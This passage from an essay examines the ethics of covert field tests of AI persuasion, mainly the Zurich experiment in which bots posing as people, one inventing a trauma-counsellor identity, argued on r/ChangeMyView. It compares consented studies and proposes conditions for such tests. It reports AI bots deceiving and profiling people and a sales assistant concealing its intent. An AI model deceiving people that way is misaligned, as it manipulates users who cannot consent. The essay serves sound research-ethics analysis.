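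In April 2021, a batch of poor patches from the same research group led maintainers to suspect a second experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, replied that the community did not appreciate being experimented on. He banned contributions from the whole university and began removing its earlier ones. Developers then checked more than 400 of the university's past patches and found the great majority sound. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted.

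The researchers had planned carefully for harm to the software but not to its maintainers. Reviewing a few bad patches takes perhaps a few hours, but once the maintainers learned of the deception, they could no longer assume anything from the university was honest, and checking it all took far longer. r/ChangeMyView's moderators had a similar experience.

The Minnesota case also gives little support to the existing-misuse argument because the researchers were mainly showing that an attacker *could* get deliberately flawed patches past Linux reviewers. They had no evidence that such patches were already common. When a company tests its own defences, a manager usually authorises a fake attack without telling the staff who will face it. The Minnesota team could have asked the Linux project's leaders for similar permission without alerting most of the reviewers.

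### Aycock and Sullins against "no worse off"

John Aycock, a computer scientist, and John Sullins, a philosopher, use the phishing experiments and the Torpig takeover to argue that "no worse off" is a very low bar and a poor justification for security research. They think it reflects a naive utilitarianism that treats an act as ethical if it benefits society or at least does no net harm. Researchers who think this way can overlook a person's right not to be deceived.

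They also doubt that researchers can know whether the claim is true, because it is a prediction about somebody's future, and stolen passwords can cause trouble years later. The researchers make this prediction themselves, about people they haven't consulted, and their careers may benefit if the experiment goes ahead. Aycock and Sullins add that people who use criminals' tools can pick up criminals' habits. They ask whether running a botnet for ten days really fulfills a duty to protect people from botnets.

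They propose that researchers first assess the effects on everyone involved, then respect the subjects' moral rights regardless of the expected benefits, and finally meet their professional duties in handling the data. They also warn against excuses based on efficiency. If a team member says that better protection would be too difficult or expensive, the others should ask whether this reflects a real technical limit or how little that person values the subjects' interests.

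These objections are strong against experiments that add to the attacks people already face. But Aycock and Sullins paraphrase Finn and Jakobsson as saying that subjects were "no worse off", which doesn't accurately describe the phishing experiments. The subjects received an extra deceptive email, so by the researchers' own account they faced some additional risk, however small. Treating both kinds of experiment as examples of the same excuse makes it harder to see when that excuse is good.

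The best reply to Aycock and Sullins is *Spamalytics*, which they don't discuss. Its researchers could predict fairly safely that recipients would be no worse off, because each altered email would have reached the same person anyway with a more dangerous link. They also held themselves to a higher standard, undertaking to reduce harm wherever there was a threat to users' property. They did judge on the subjects' behalf, but it is hard to imagine anyone preferring the criminals' software to the harmless program. They couldn't have asked these people beforehand, because nobody knew which of the millions of recipients would click. Leaving the spam alone out of respect for their autonomy would have meant letting criminals infect their computers.

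This reply works less well for Torpig. People differ more over who may hold their passwords than over whether they want a virus, so the researchers' judgement was a less reliable guide to what the victims would have accepted. The team could say that its records would help protect the victims' accounts. That justifies keeping the data needed to notify people, but it doesn't necessarily justify every other analysis of it. The reply doesn't work at all for the phishing or link-spam experiments, because they exposed their subjects to something those people would otherwise have been spared.

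### What the Menlo Report asks for

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, became the usual ethical reference for security research. It adapts the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles for medical and behavioural research, to research involving computers and networks. Under the Menlo principles, researchers should respect persons, which ordinarily means getting their informed consent. They should also weigh probable harms against benefits, share the burdens and benefits of research fairly, and respect the law and the public interest, which includes being open about their methods and accountable for the results.

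Its most useful change for this debate is to consider whether a project could harm anyone, not only its official research subjects. It also says that researchers should respect people who are affected without being the target. Under that approach, an ethics board could not have dismissed the Linux experiment just because it studied a reviewing process. The board would have had to consider the maintainers, and the board in the Zurich case would have had to consider the moderators and other forum members.

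*The Menlo Report* says that informing the owners of hundreds of thousands of computers in a botnet may be impossible, so a review board may waive consent if the usual conditions are met. It also suggests that a service provider can sometimes consent on its customers' behalf, or at least receive a warning and act on it. But it says that one person's consent doesn't commit the other members of a group, and that researchers shouldn't choose a population because it is convenient.

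According to one passage, which appears to support the existing-misuse argument, boards must evaluate risks "in the context of what at-risk individuals actually experience" when they use computers normally. In its example, a researcher runs live malicious software on a protected machine to see how it communicates with the criminals controlling it. Despite the precautions, the software might escape and infect other computers. The board should consider that risk in light of the crashes and infections users experience every day, and weigh it against what the researcher may learn.

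The researcher in this example is trying not to infect anyone. Everyday infections help the board judge how serious the small risk remaining after precautions is. They would be a much worse reason to infect people on purpose, and the Zurich team deceived people on purpose. Under the passage, the board must also weigh the benefits, so a familiar risk isn't automatically acceptable.

*The Menlo Report* also notes that a researcher might ask to skip debriefing for a reason like Finn and Jakobsson's, that subjects would suffer more from learning of the deception than from the malicious acts themselves. It leaves the decision to the ethics board, which would have to weigh that claim against the value of the knowledge. The report contains no means of enforcement, however, so in practice much depends on the conferences where security researchers publish.

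### What the conferences require

USENIX, which runs a leading security conference, published ethics guidelines for 2025 that partly agree with Aycock and Sullins's position. Authors must consider both tangible harms and violations of rights that cause no tangible harm, such as a breach of the right to informed consent. Approval from an ethics board doesn't settle whether a study is ethical, because boards may not understand security research. This conflicts with West and colleagues' proposal that reviewers defer to the boards.

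Several of the guidelines would apply directly to a covert test on a forum.

- Researchers who experiment on live services without consent should try to reduce even small risks, by running a smaller experiment or using another method, including a harder one.
- That somebody has done a similar experiment before doesn't automatically justify doing it again.
- If an experiment breaks a service's terms of use, the paper should explain why.
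- Researchers who deceive participants should debrief them, even if the deception was mild.
- It is unethical to foresee a bad outcome, go ahead anyway and then advise others on how to avoid it.

The USENIX guideline on earlier experiments concerns researchers, but its reasoning also applies to crimes. USENIX doesn't accept an earlier study as a sufficient reason for a new one, even though the earlier study had a purpose that might have justified it. An earlier spam campaign had no such purpose, so it is a weaker precedent.

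For its 2026 conference, USENIX required an ethics appendix that either analysed the effects on stakeholders or justified another approach. In the university lecture *Ethics in Security and Privacy 2*, Li (2026) explains that stakeholders include everyone the research may affect, from the research team and companies to society at large. According to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*, authors also had to declare that they had considered the ethics of their work and believed it to be ethical, and the organisers could reject a paper without full review if its statements were missing or inadequate. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* reports that two other leading conferences, IEEE Security and Privacy and ACM CCS, have also stressed ethical review.

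For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper and may reject one on those grounds alone. The organisers expect established methods to need little discussion, so that authors and reviewers can concentrate on research with new or substantial risks. That is sensible if reviewers can recognise such research, but a covert test could look established simply because many teams have run similar ones.

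All these rules have limited reach. Reviewers see a paper after the experiment, when they can prevent only publication. The Linux paper passed review at a leading conference before the maintainers' anger led to its withdrawal. A conference's rules also don't bind a company that never intends to publish.

### Which precedents support the argument

| Precedent | What the researchers did to the existing attacks | Support for the existing-misuse argument |
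|---|---|---|
| *Spamalytics* | Replaced dangerous links with harmless ones | Strong |
| Torpig | Diverted stolen data from the thieves | Fairly strong, except on privacy |
| Phishing experiments | Added fake emails | Weak |
| Blog and forum spam | Added links where spam was common | Weak, though reviewers accepted it |
| Wikipedia spam | Added links where spam was fairly rare | None |
| Linux patches | Added flawed patches to show that attackers could | None |

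The additions were not all wrong. A phishing test that an employer has approved, with an opt-out and a debriefing, may be acceptable because the harm is small and the people responsible have agreed. Those reasons would apply equally in a workplace that had never received a phishing email. The existing attack was essential to the justification only in the substitutions, because without it the researchers would have had nothing to make safer.

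The Zurich experiment added its bots' comments to the forum without replacing any propagandist's comments. To test substitution instead, someone would have to intercept a real deceptive campaign and change what its accounts posted. Reddit might be able to do this to a bot network it had discovered, and an AI company might be able to do it to propagandists using its model.

Even then, *Spamalytics* would be a doubtful precedent. Kanich and colleagues couldn't stop Storm, because its machines found other relays when one failed. Reddit can ban a bot's account and an AI company can close a customer's, although the operators may come back under other names. If a ban would have protected readers for a while, a company that instead kept a milder version of the campaign running would be deceiving people it could have protected.

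## What a covert field test can show that other studies cannot

A test that adds to the deception on a forum might still be justified if it taught researchers something important that they could not learn any other way. A waiver of consent depends partly on whether a study with consent could answer the question. When an ethics board weighs risks against benefits, it should likewise count as a benefit only what the test would add to the results of safer studies.

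### Why researchers want subjects who don't know

People who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully, try to please the researchers or guess what the study is about. Researchers also often pay them to finish conversations they might otherwise abandon. Someone who meets a propaganda bot online is neither warned nor paid, and can scroll past. In *Can AI Change Your View?*, the Zurich team gave reasons like these for running its experiment outside the laboratory. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), tightly controlled studies also do not capture how real-world influence builds up over many interactions and channels.

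Asking for consent also changes who takes part. Kalla and two co-authors emailed 4.97 million registered voters about their study of a stealthy chatbot, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. About 73% of those invited had voted in 2024, compared with 83% of those in the experiment. A covert test can reach people who would not have answered the email.

Despite these advantages, a field experiment has ecological validity only for settings like its own. The Zurich team drew conclusions about botnets and election interference from a forum where posters ask strangers to argue with them, which most targets of propaganda haven't done.

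The experiment also could not show whether secrecy mattered. To find out how much awareness of a study changes the results, researchers have to compare people who know about it with people who don't, using the same arguments and measure of success. None of the Zurich posters knew about the study, so the team had no comparison group.

### What the Zurich data could establish

The team commented on 1,061 posts and discarded the 583 that later disappeared. A post may disappear because its writer loses interest or because a moderator removes it, and either may be more likely when the writer isn't engaging with the replies. If so, the remaining posts came disproportionately from people ready to award a delta.

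If the three conditions were about the same size, the bots earned a delta on around 70 of the 478 surviving posts, or 15%. If they would have earned none on the discarded posts, their rate across all 1,061 would be 6.6%. The discarded posts could therefore shrink the bots' advantage from five times the 2.7% rate for human comments to about two and a half times, but they probably don't account for all of it.

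The team also planned to discard any post where the bot's comment was ethically problematic or revealed that an AI had written it. Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, quotes the analysis plan, under which a researcher would review each comment "before or shortly after its publication" and delete any such comment. Discarding the comments in which a bot gave itself away makes the bots look better at passing for people than they were. The timing of the review also means that members could have read some comments before any researcher had approved them.

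The human figure of 2.7% is the share of ordinary direct replies that won a delta, not the result of a control group. The people who wrote those replies hadn't necessarily tried very hard, whereas each bot comment was picked as the best of sixteen drafts. The team also made a fairer comparison with 'experts', members who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year and had already earned at least 30 deltas. The personalised bots did better than 98% of these experts and the generic bots better than 96%. Experts can also choose posts they have a good answer to, while the bots replied to whatever posts came up, except those that needed recent knowledge.

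The comparison with experts makes it hard to attribute the bots' success to lazy human commenters. But it doesn't show that the bots argued better, because they could also lie about who they were. A human expert who has never been a trauma counsellor can't honestly argue from that experience. The team did not randomly assign some bots to invent life stories and others to argue without them, so nobody can tell how much of the bots' advantage came from fabrication.

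Every post in the experiment received a bot's comment, so there were also no untreated posts. Suppose a poster is ready to concede a point to the first person who makes it well. A bot that replies within about 15 minutes may collect a delta that a human would have earned an hour later, while the poster's opinion ends up where it would have been anyway. The team checked that the speed of the replies didn't explain the bots' higher rate of deltas, but that check doesn't show how many posters would have changed their minds without a bot. To measure how much the bots changed opinions, the team would have had to leave some posts alone at random and count how many of those posters awarded a delta to anyone. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* adds that the experiment had no controls for trolls, for other bots or for the way the forum's reward system works.

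A delta can also mean several things. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of 3,051 older posts from the forum, distinguishes among full reversals, modified opinions, and concessions that somebody made a good point. The Zurich team counted all deltas alike. Posters award them in public, on a forum whose members admire open-mindedness, so some deltas may express thanks more than a change of belief. The team also reported no follow-up, so it could not tell whether a poster who awarded a delta still held the new opinion a month later.

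Random assignment supports comparisons between the three kinds of bot if posts disappeared at similar rates for each. The model trained on old winning comments did about half as well as the generic bots. Even this result is hard to interpret, because the generic replies came from a mixture of three models and the trained bot used a version of only one of them.

So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that AI comments, some of them dishonest, win deltas on r/ChangeMyView much more often than ordinary human comments do. It is weak evidence about lasting changes of belief and about people who haven't asked for an argument.

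### OpenAI's test on old threads

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), a safety report on one of the company's models, describes a test that used the same forum without posting anything on it. OpenAI collected existing posts along with human replies that had been persuasive, and had its models write replies to the same posts. Human evaluators read each post with either a human or an AI reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, producing 3,000 ratings.

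Each model's result was a percentile, here the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply scored higher than a randomly chosen human one. All four models scored roughly 80–90%. In one respect this test was harder than the Zurich one, because the human replies had already persuaded somebody.

But the evaluators rated only how persuasive a reply seemed, and they may be bad at predicting what would persuade the person who wrote the post. The models might also have seen some of the old threads in training, including the winning arguments. The test deceives no one and is a reasonable way to rank models against each other and against people, but it can't measure whether a reply changes anyone's mind.

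### Experiments on people who agreed

Larger experiments have measured changes of opinion directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after the conversation. Unlike the Zurich experiment, the study had a control group, whose members had no persuasive conversation.

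The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

They also tested personalisation, one of the main questions in the Zurich experiment. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added 0.43 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. In the Zurich data, the personalised bots won deltas 1.2 percentage points more often than the generic ones, but with about 160 posts in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 7 points in favour of the generic bots to 10 points in favour of the personalised ones. The two scales differ, but only the first result is precise enough to be useful.

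Collecting posts for longer would hardly have helped. The team would have needed about 16,000 posts in each group to detect a difference of 1.2 points by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). At 478 usable posts every four months, that would have taken more than twenty years. An ethics board could have calculated this beforehand, and it should have been reluctant to approve profiling people without their knowledge for a comparison so unlikely to detect a small effect.

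Consented experiments can also measure what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had British participants talk to an AI and then asked whether they wanted to sign a real petition. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. In the larger of two studies, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a control conversation on a neutral topic. The researchers debriefed everyone afterwards.

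The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first study (0.05) and small and statistically insignificant in the second (0.18). This is a problem for any study that measures only stated opinions, such as one that counts deltas. The Zurich team worried about manipulated elections, but even a perfect count of deltas might be little help in predicting how people would vote.

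Participants in such experiments don't need to know everything. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people who often read e-books browsed a real catalogue and chose one to keep. They didn't know that the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When an AI assistant actively promoted those books, 61% of people chose one, and only 18% detected the bias. When the assistant also concealed its intentions, fewer than 10% detected it. The researchers could recruit people openly because the experiment only required them to hide the sales pitch.

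### Platforms built for research

An experiment can also copy the look of social media. For *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?*, Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues (2026) built a phone app called Spark Social and recruited 2,282 American adults to try it. Each participant spent 15 minutes discussing energy and the climate with six other accounts, all AI bots with invented occupations and politics. The bots wrote 92% of the posts and comments.

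The consent form told participants that they might interact with bots, but according to the researchers, participants still believed that the accounts belonged to other users. A general warning may therefore not ruin a study of bots that pass for people, as long as participants don't know which accounts are bots. When the Zurich team claimed that an "unaware setting was necessary," it did not distinguish between not knowing that bots might be present and not knowing which accounts were bots.

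The researchers tested whether a platform's design could make people more curious. When the app encouraged curiosity, the share of participants' posts that contained a question rose from 52% to between 75% and 79%. Researchers could use the same app to study persuasion by giving some of the bots a position to argue for.

Neubrander and colleagues acknowledge that a polite 15-minute session differs from ordinary social media, where people meet hostile strangers and return day after day. Participants have no reputation or friends on the app. A longer study could reduce these differences but not remove them, because nobody can build a community with years of shared history for an experiment.

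### Tests on the researchers' own posts

Testing whether platforms can stop bots may not require human subjects. Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Bot Policies*, set up automated accounts on eight platforms and had them post little more than the word "test". On Reddit, the researchers used a forum they had created. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before a fourth got through, but every platform eventually let a bot post, and none had removed the posts by the end of July, about seven weeks after the checks began.

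The team had consulted its ethics board and decided not to interact with other users. It therefore couldn't learn whether a platform recognises AI-written arguments, because its posts said only "test", or whether conversations give bots away, because its accounts never replied to anyone. Someone who wanted those answers could ask a forum's moderators to approve a trial, or could have the bots talk to volunteers.

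*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports a test run for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. The researchers published 126 non-political posts from 28 fake accounts of their own on seven platforms, then bought likes, comments, shares and followers for them from ten commercial sellers. The sellers used real commercial bots, but the bots' activity was directed at the researchers. The team identified 30,011 fake accounts and checked on them five weeks later. Platforms had removed half of them on average, but the rate ranged from 96% on VKontakte, a Russian network, to 4% on TikTok.

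This design was not completely harmless. The team also bought fake accounts and used them to place advertisements, which received 206,234 views. Platforms show advertisements to ordinary users, so these probably reached the public. The team also paid about $230 in total to sellers who manipulate social media for a living. One of them had received an estimated $265,000 in about two years, so the payment can't have made much difference to that business. Still, the main experiment measured platforms' defences on a large scale without trying to persuade anyone.

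### Do laboratory effects hold in the field?

The best argument for field tests is that laboratory results might be badly wrong about ordinary life. The experiment by Kalla and co-authors suggests that this can happen, since eight weeks of covert argument had only about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. Anyone who had studied only open conversations would have greatly overestimated what a company could achieve by secretly altering its chatbot.

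Part of the gap arose because the chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations. For participants who encountered its arguments because of the experiment, the estimated effect was twice as large, but still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest of the gap may exist because passing remarks are less persuasive. The sentences that named the policy totaled 54 words in a typical stealthy conversation and 212 in an open one. Participants who had more of the stealthy conversations were no more persuaded.

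Everyone in the experiment had given informed consent, and the form mentioned that they might encounter persuasive information, so the difference between the two results can't come from only one group knowing about the study. Participants were also far more likely to think that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 1.55 standard deviations compared with 0.13 for the stealthy one, yet it persuaded them much more. The two chatbots also differed in how much they said, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of awareness, but it counts against the assumption that people who notice an attempt to persuade them must be harder to influence.

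Like a laboratory study, the Zurich experiment delivered a full argument to people who had asked for one. It therefore measured how often persuasion works once it reaches someone who is paying attention. It could not show how often propaganda reaches people at all.

Consented studies still cannot measure how people respond when they have had no warning at all. The people in the eight-week study had at least a vague warning, and Kalla and co-authors list this among the features that may have made their effect smaller than a determined company's would be. A covert test could measure the unwarned response if it had a control group and a matching group of people who knew about the test. The result would help researchers adjust the findings of the consented studies, and this is the strongest scientific case for such a test.

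### The observation dilemma

Existing misuse weakens the case for a covert field test and gives researchers no reason to add more. If deceptive bots are common on a forum, they are already doing to its members what the researchers propose to do, so researchers can study the effects without deceiving anyone. If such bots are rare, the argument's premise that misuse is widespread is false.

A defender of covert field tests can reply that observing propagandists' bots is a poor substitute for an experiment, because propagandists choose their targets. If their bots mostly answer people who are already wavering, those people will change their minds more often than others even if the bots persuade nobody. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding at random who meets a bot.

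The reply is right about simple observation, but researchers can also randomise protection from bots. Suppose moderators have time to check only some threads closely. They could choose those threads by lottery, remove any bots they find and compare the results with the other threads. The study would not add any bots, and moderators would not have to leave up comments they know to be deceptive.

This design is less efficient than posting bots, because most checks find nothing. If a share *s* of threads contains a deceptive bot and a check removes a fraction *r* of those bots in time, the average difference between checked and unchecked threads is only *s* × *r* times the effect of one bot. The number of threads a study needs grows with the square of that dilution, so compared with an experiment that puts a bot in every thread of its treatment group, it needs about 1 ÷ (*s* × *r*)² times as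 many. With checks that catch half the bots:

| Share of threads with a deceptive bot | Threads needed, compared with posting bots |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10,000 times as many |
| 10% | 400 times as many |
| 50% | 16 times as many |
| 90% | 5 times as many |

The defender's reply therefore has force where misuse is moderately common. The Zurich team took four months to reach 1,061 posts. At that rate, reaching sixteen times as many on one forum would take more than five years. Researchers would have to work with several forums at once or find better ways to catch bots. But the reply gets weaker as misuse becomes more common, which is when the existing-misuse argument is supposed to get stronger.

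The defender can also object that researchers can't reliably tell which comments come from bots. In the earlier detector example, only a quarter of the flagged comments were AI-written, so comparing flagged comments with the rest would show only about a quarter of the true difference. This is a serious limitation, but it also weakens the defender's own case, because if bots can't be identified well enough to study, it is hard to prove that the forum is full of them.

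A researcher who knows a detector's error rates can estimate how many comments are AI-written without knowing which ones, so a defender could establish the first premise and still lack a list of bots to study. But such lists can also come from sources other than detectors. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues knew that their 30,011 accounts were fake because they had paid for the accounts' services. They then found that such accounts were also promoting mostly cryptocurrency scams and commercial products, along with a growing amount of political material. The Zurich comments are another list of known bot comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed could study their tactics without posting any more. Such lists over-represent cheap bots and bots that somebody has exposed, so the most skilful ones will be missing.

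Observation also can't show what a model can do if propagandists haven't started using it. Researchers may reasonably want to know this before propagandists adopt the model, but testing it would do something to people that no existing bot does, so the existing-misuse argument doesn't apply to the test.

The earlier calculation of marginal harm weakens the defence further. On the curve most favourable to the defender, a test's harm falls to a twentieth only when other people's deceptive comments outnumber the test's own by a hundred to one. For the 1,532 comments in the Zurich archive, that ratio would require about 150,000 from other people. A team that could show those comments existed would have a hundred times as much material to study as its own bots produced.

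## Conditions for testing AI systems on the public

A field test can occasionally answer a question that safer studies can't, so banning all such tests would mean losing those answers. Researchers have proposed several sets of conditions for allowing them. The proposals differ most in how much weight they give to the presence of other people's bots.

### Existing proposals

Psychologists sometimes use confederates, actors who pose as fellow participants in an experiment. Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016), in *Bots as Virtual Confederates*, proposed three guidelines for giving this role to bots. The first, which they derived from the US definition of minimal risk, is that a research bot should not expose people to anything they wouldn't encounter anyway. Under it, researchers should use bots only in communities that already have them, and the bots should do nothing unusual there.

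The rule allows a test only if bots are already in use, so that the experiment is not anyone's first encounter with a bot. This is close to the existing-misuse argument, which treats existing bots as an excuse for a test rather than a precondition. The existing bots do not have to be harmful. One of the paper's examples is a popular Twitter account that reported edits to Wikipedia made from the US Congress.

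The second guideline is to prevent direct harm, even where harmful behaviour is normal, so a research bot shouldn't harass anyone on a website where harassment is common. Krafft and colleagues also advise against bots that misstate facts or are "unduly personal". The Zurich team could have argued that its bots met the first guideline, because r/ChangeMyView already had bots and the team added few comments. But inventing the trauma counsellor plainly broke the second. The third guideline is to weigh the costs and benefits for the particular site, after consulting people who know it.

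A bot that does nothing unusual may still be unsafe, because it can change what many people read. Krafft and colleagues approve of a bot that upvotes random posts on Reddit, provided that the forum already has bots and the votes are few, but they also cite research in which a small early boost made items more popular later. They acknowledge that their guidelines would probably satisfy an ethics board without fully respecting people's autonomy. They say a stricter version would allow research bots only where people know that bots are present.

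Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, start from medicine. In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or study a disease. A "social challenge study" deliberately exposes people or communities to risks such as deception or loss of privacy, as the Zurich experiment and the flawed Linux patches did. Volunteers in a medical trial know what they have agreed to, get a measured dose and have doctors nearby. People who meet a covert bot have none of these protections, so Sen and colleagues give the researchers extra duties:

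- justify the deception to an oversight board;
- show that no less harmful method would work;
- limit how much people see, how often they see it and how upsetting it is;
- where possible, debrief people thoroughly and let them withdraw their data;
- get permission from the platform or its moderators if individuals can't consent;
- be open about how they did the study and what its limits are.

The medical comparison also applies to existing misuse. Where a disease is widespread, a challenge trial may add little to a volunteer's risk, but Sen and colleagues point out that the total risk remains high. They would exclude people at high risk of infection because of social injustice. By the same reasoning, researchers shouldn't choose a forum on the grounds that nobody protects its members from scammers.

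The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's statement on the Zurich experiment responds to a single case rather than offering a checklist. It holds that the researchers failed the forum, the people who encountered the bots, other researchers and the marginalised groups whose members the bots impersonated. Those groups include people who have never visited Reddit. A real survivor of abuse may find it harder to be heard once readers know that an AI invented a similar story. The Coalition also fears that companies will use such scandals as an excuse to restrict public-interest research while they continue to experiment on their own users. It asks ethics boards, journals and peer reviewers to be especially vigilant, and regulators and companies to support openness about experiments on the public, whoever runs them.

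All three proposals count harm to communities as well as to individuals. They also rely heavily on ethics boards, which is a weakness because the Zurich board's advice was not binding. The proposals differ over whom else to involve. Krafft and colleagues recommend consulting people who know the site, Sen and colleagues want a community's permission when individuals can't consent, and the Coalition puts more weight on telling the public.

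### Need and local measurement

A reviewer can save work by first checking whether anyone needs the test. The team should name a decision that the result could inform, then explain why experiments with consent or archives of known bots couldn't inform it. Sen and colleagues think online researchers nearly always have some alternative, so they ask whether that alternative would give knowledge of equal validity, scale and realism. That standard is too lenient towards field tests, because no substitute for a live forum is quite as realistic. It would be better to ask whether the extra realism could change the decision. If Reddit would ban undisclosed persuasion bots whether they won deltas 10% or 18% of the time, a more realistic measurement of the rate wouldn't affect its decision.

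Evidence of real campaigns can make research on defences more urgent and help researchers choose which tactics to study, but it can't show that a particular experiment would produce a useful answer.

The team should then measure the misuse in the setting where it wants to work. It should count the bots and ask some of the questions Krafft and colleagues suggest, such as what the existing bots do, whether members know about them, and whether the people likely to meet the research bots would be upset. Every account wrongly flagged as a bot strengthens a case that relies on existing misuse, so someone outside the team should choose the detector's threshold, or the team should fix it before seeing any results.

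If the count is high, the team should give the moderators its list of suspicious accounts before adding any accounts of its own. The test must still meet all the later conditions.

### Substitution, exposure and disguise

If researchers can answer their question by making an existing attack less harmful, they should do that instead of creating a new one. They can also use a honeypot, a decoy that attracts real attackers. A team studying scam emails, for example, could publish decoy addresses and record what arrives. As Sen and colleagues note, honeypots reveal existing attackers without creating new ones. The people they deceive are mostly the attackers. Both methods depend on existing misuse, but that misuse doesn't help to justify a new attack by the researchers.

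A team that has to add AI comments or messages should accept a fixed cap on the total number, including those from other teams' tests. A cap set as a share of existing bot traffic would rise whenever spammers became more active, and could also rise because of the research itself. Suppose a forum receives 90 AI comments a day and each team may add 10% to the existing total. The first team may add 9, and if the next team counts those as existing traffic, it may add 9.9. If ten teams each add the maximum allowed in this way, the forum will receive 233 AI comments a day, 143 of them from researchers.

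A shared cap on tests works only if someone keeps a register of them. The moderators are the obvious choice, but teams that test covertly would never appear on it. Existing misuse may be a reason to lower the cap, because moderators who are already close to capacity can take on little more work, and the right cap may be zero if they are overwhelmed.

The bots should not claim identities or experiences, and the researchers should not profile the people they address. Krafft and colleagues are more permissive about identity, since one of their proposed designs randomly varies a bot's apparent gender. Inventing a first name is a much smaller lie than falsely claiming to have been raped, but a neutral username works for most experiments, and using one means reviewers don't have to decide which lies are small enough.

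Propagandists may rely on false identities, and under this condition researchers can't measure in the field how much those identities add to persuasiveness. They can still test false identities on people who have agreed to take part, or study ones that others have already used, including those in the Zurich archive. For example, they can study scammers who pose as counsellors, but the fact that scammers do this doesn't make it any kinder for researchers to do it to the same victims.

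### Permission, notice and debriefing

Researchers should get permission from whoever runs the setting, which means the moderators and the platform on a forum, or the owner of a computer network. Krafft and colleagues would let researchers break a site's terms of service if the question can't be answered otherwise, the benefits outweigh the harm and an ethics board approves. This exception is too wide, because a team could invoke it for almost any covert test on a forum that bans covert bots. Existing misuse may persuade moderators to agree, since they may want to know how well their defences work, but researchers should still ask them rather than assume they would see the benefit.

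Members also need a way to refuse. Krafft and colleagues warn that privately messaging everyone to ask for consent could be more intrusive than the experiment. A single public notice with a way to opt out, as in the AI Scientist test, avoids this problem. The Spark Social experiment suggests that a general warning about bots need not spoil the results.

Members who vaguely know that bots exist still need a notice, because they don't know who is running the test or how to avoid it. If even a general notice would ruin the study, a reviewer should ask for stronger evidence that the study is needed and allow less risk.

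Everyone should learn afterwards which comments came from the test. Krafft and colleagues suggest announcing this on the bot's profile, but few people return to a stranger's profile. It would be more effective to post a correction under every test comment, where later readers will also see it, and to write to everyone who replied. The moderators could announce these messages in advance so that people don't mistake them for a scam. Sen and colleagues add that people should be able to ask the researchers questions.

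### Stopping, repair and reporting

Before a test starts, the researchers should decide what would make them stop it. Stopping in time is harder in a covert test, because people can't report being upset by a deception until they know about it. If members know in general terms that a test is happening, it can proceed in stages. The researchers could tell the first 100 people which comments came from AI, ask how they feel about it, and continue only if the answers are reassuring.

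Even then, if nobody in a sample of 100 reports distress, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% by the usual 95% standard. In a study that addresses 1,500 people, that could mean 45 distressed people. Researchers can use existing misuse to improve their predictions by first interviewing people whom real bots have deceived, since these people know which deceptions hurt.

Researchers should also stop a test once they have the answer. If AI replies win a delta 15% of the time and human replies 2.7% of the time, about 85 of each are enough to detect the difference by the usual standards. More than half of the posts in the Zurich experiment later disappeared, so the team would have needed about 190 AI replies to end up with 85, but it answered 1,061 posts. The team couldn't have known the size of the gap beforehand, but it could have planned an early check, with a stricter statistical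 standard to allow for analyzing the data twice. The additional posts were most useful for comparing the different kinds of bot, though there were still far too few to tell whether profiling helped.

After the test, the researchers should repair what they can by correcting false statements, deleting any personal data they no longer need and publishing a list of their accounts. They should do this even though spammers don't. They can also build some of the repair into the test. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment in which survey questions about conspiracy theories raised people's belief in those theories by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the survey offered a choice between each theory and another explanation. A team that finds other people's bots during its work should also report them.

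Researchers should publish what they did, how many people they reached and what went wrong, even if the results are worthless or an objection keeps them from publishing a paper. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView wanted the Zurich team not to publish, partly so that nobody would benefit from the experiment. An account of the team's conduct would not have conflicted with that wish. Other teams also need such accounts to know how much of a shared cap remains.

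### Three deliberate tests

The conditions are easier to judge when applied to specific designs. The examples below are the Zurich study and two hypothetical alternatives: a redesigned study on a forum whose moderators have agreed to it, and a test that redirects an existing scam.

| Condition | Zurich study as run | Redesigned study | Redirected scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Weak | Plausible | Strong if nobody knows which defence works |
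| Local measurement | No estimate in the draft | Before the test | Messages already identified |
| Substitution | No | No | Yes |
| Cap on exposure | Chosen by the team alone | Agreed with moderators | No new messages |
| No personas or profiling | Failed | Met | Scammer's persona, exposed at the click |
| Permission | Not sought | Moderators and platform | Platform |
| Opt-out or debriefing | Debriefing through moderators | Both | Immediate warning |
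| Stopping rule | None known | Staged checks | Stop if one group does worse |
| Repair and reporting | Incomplete | Planned | Warning and public report |

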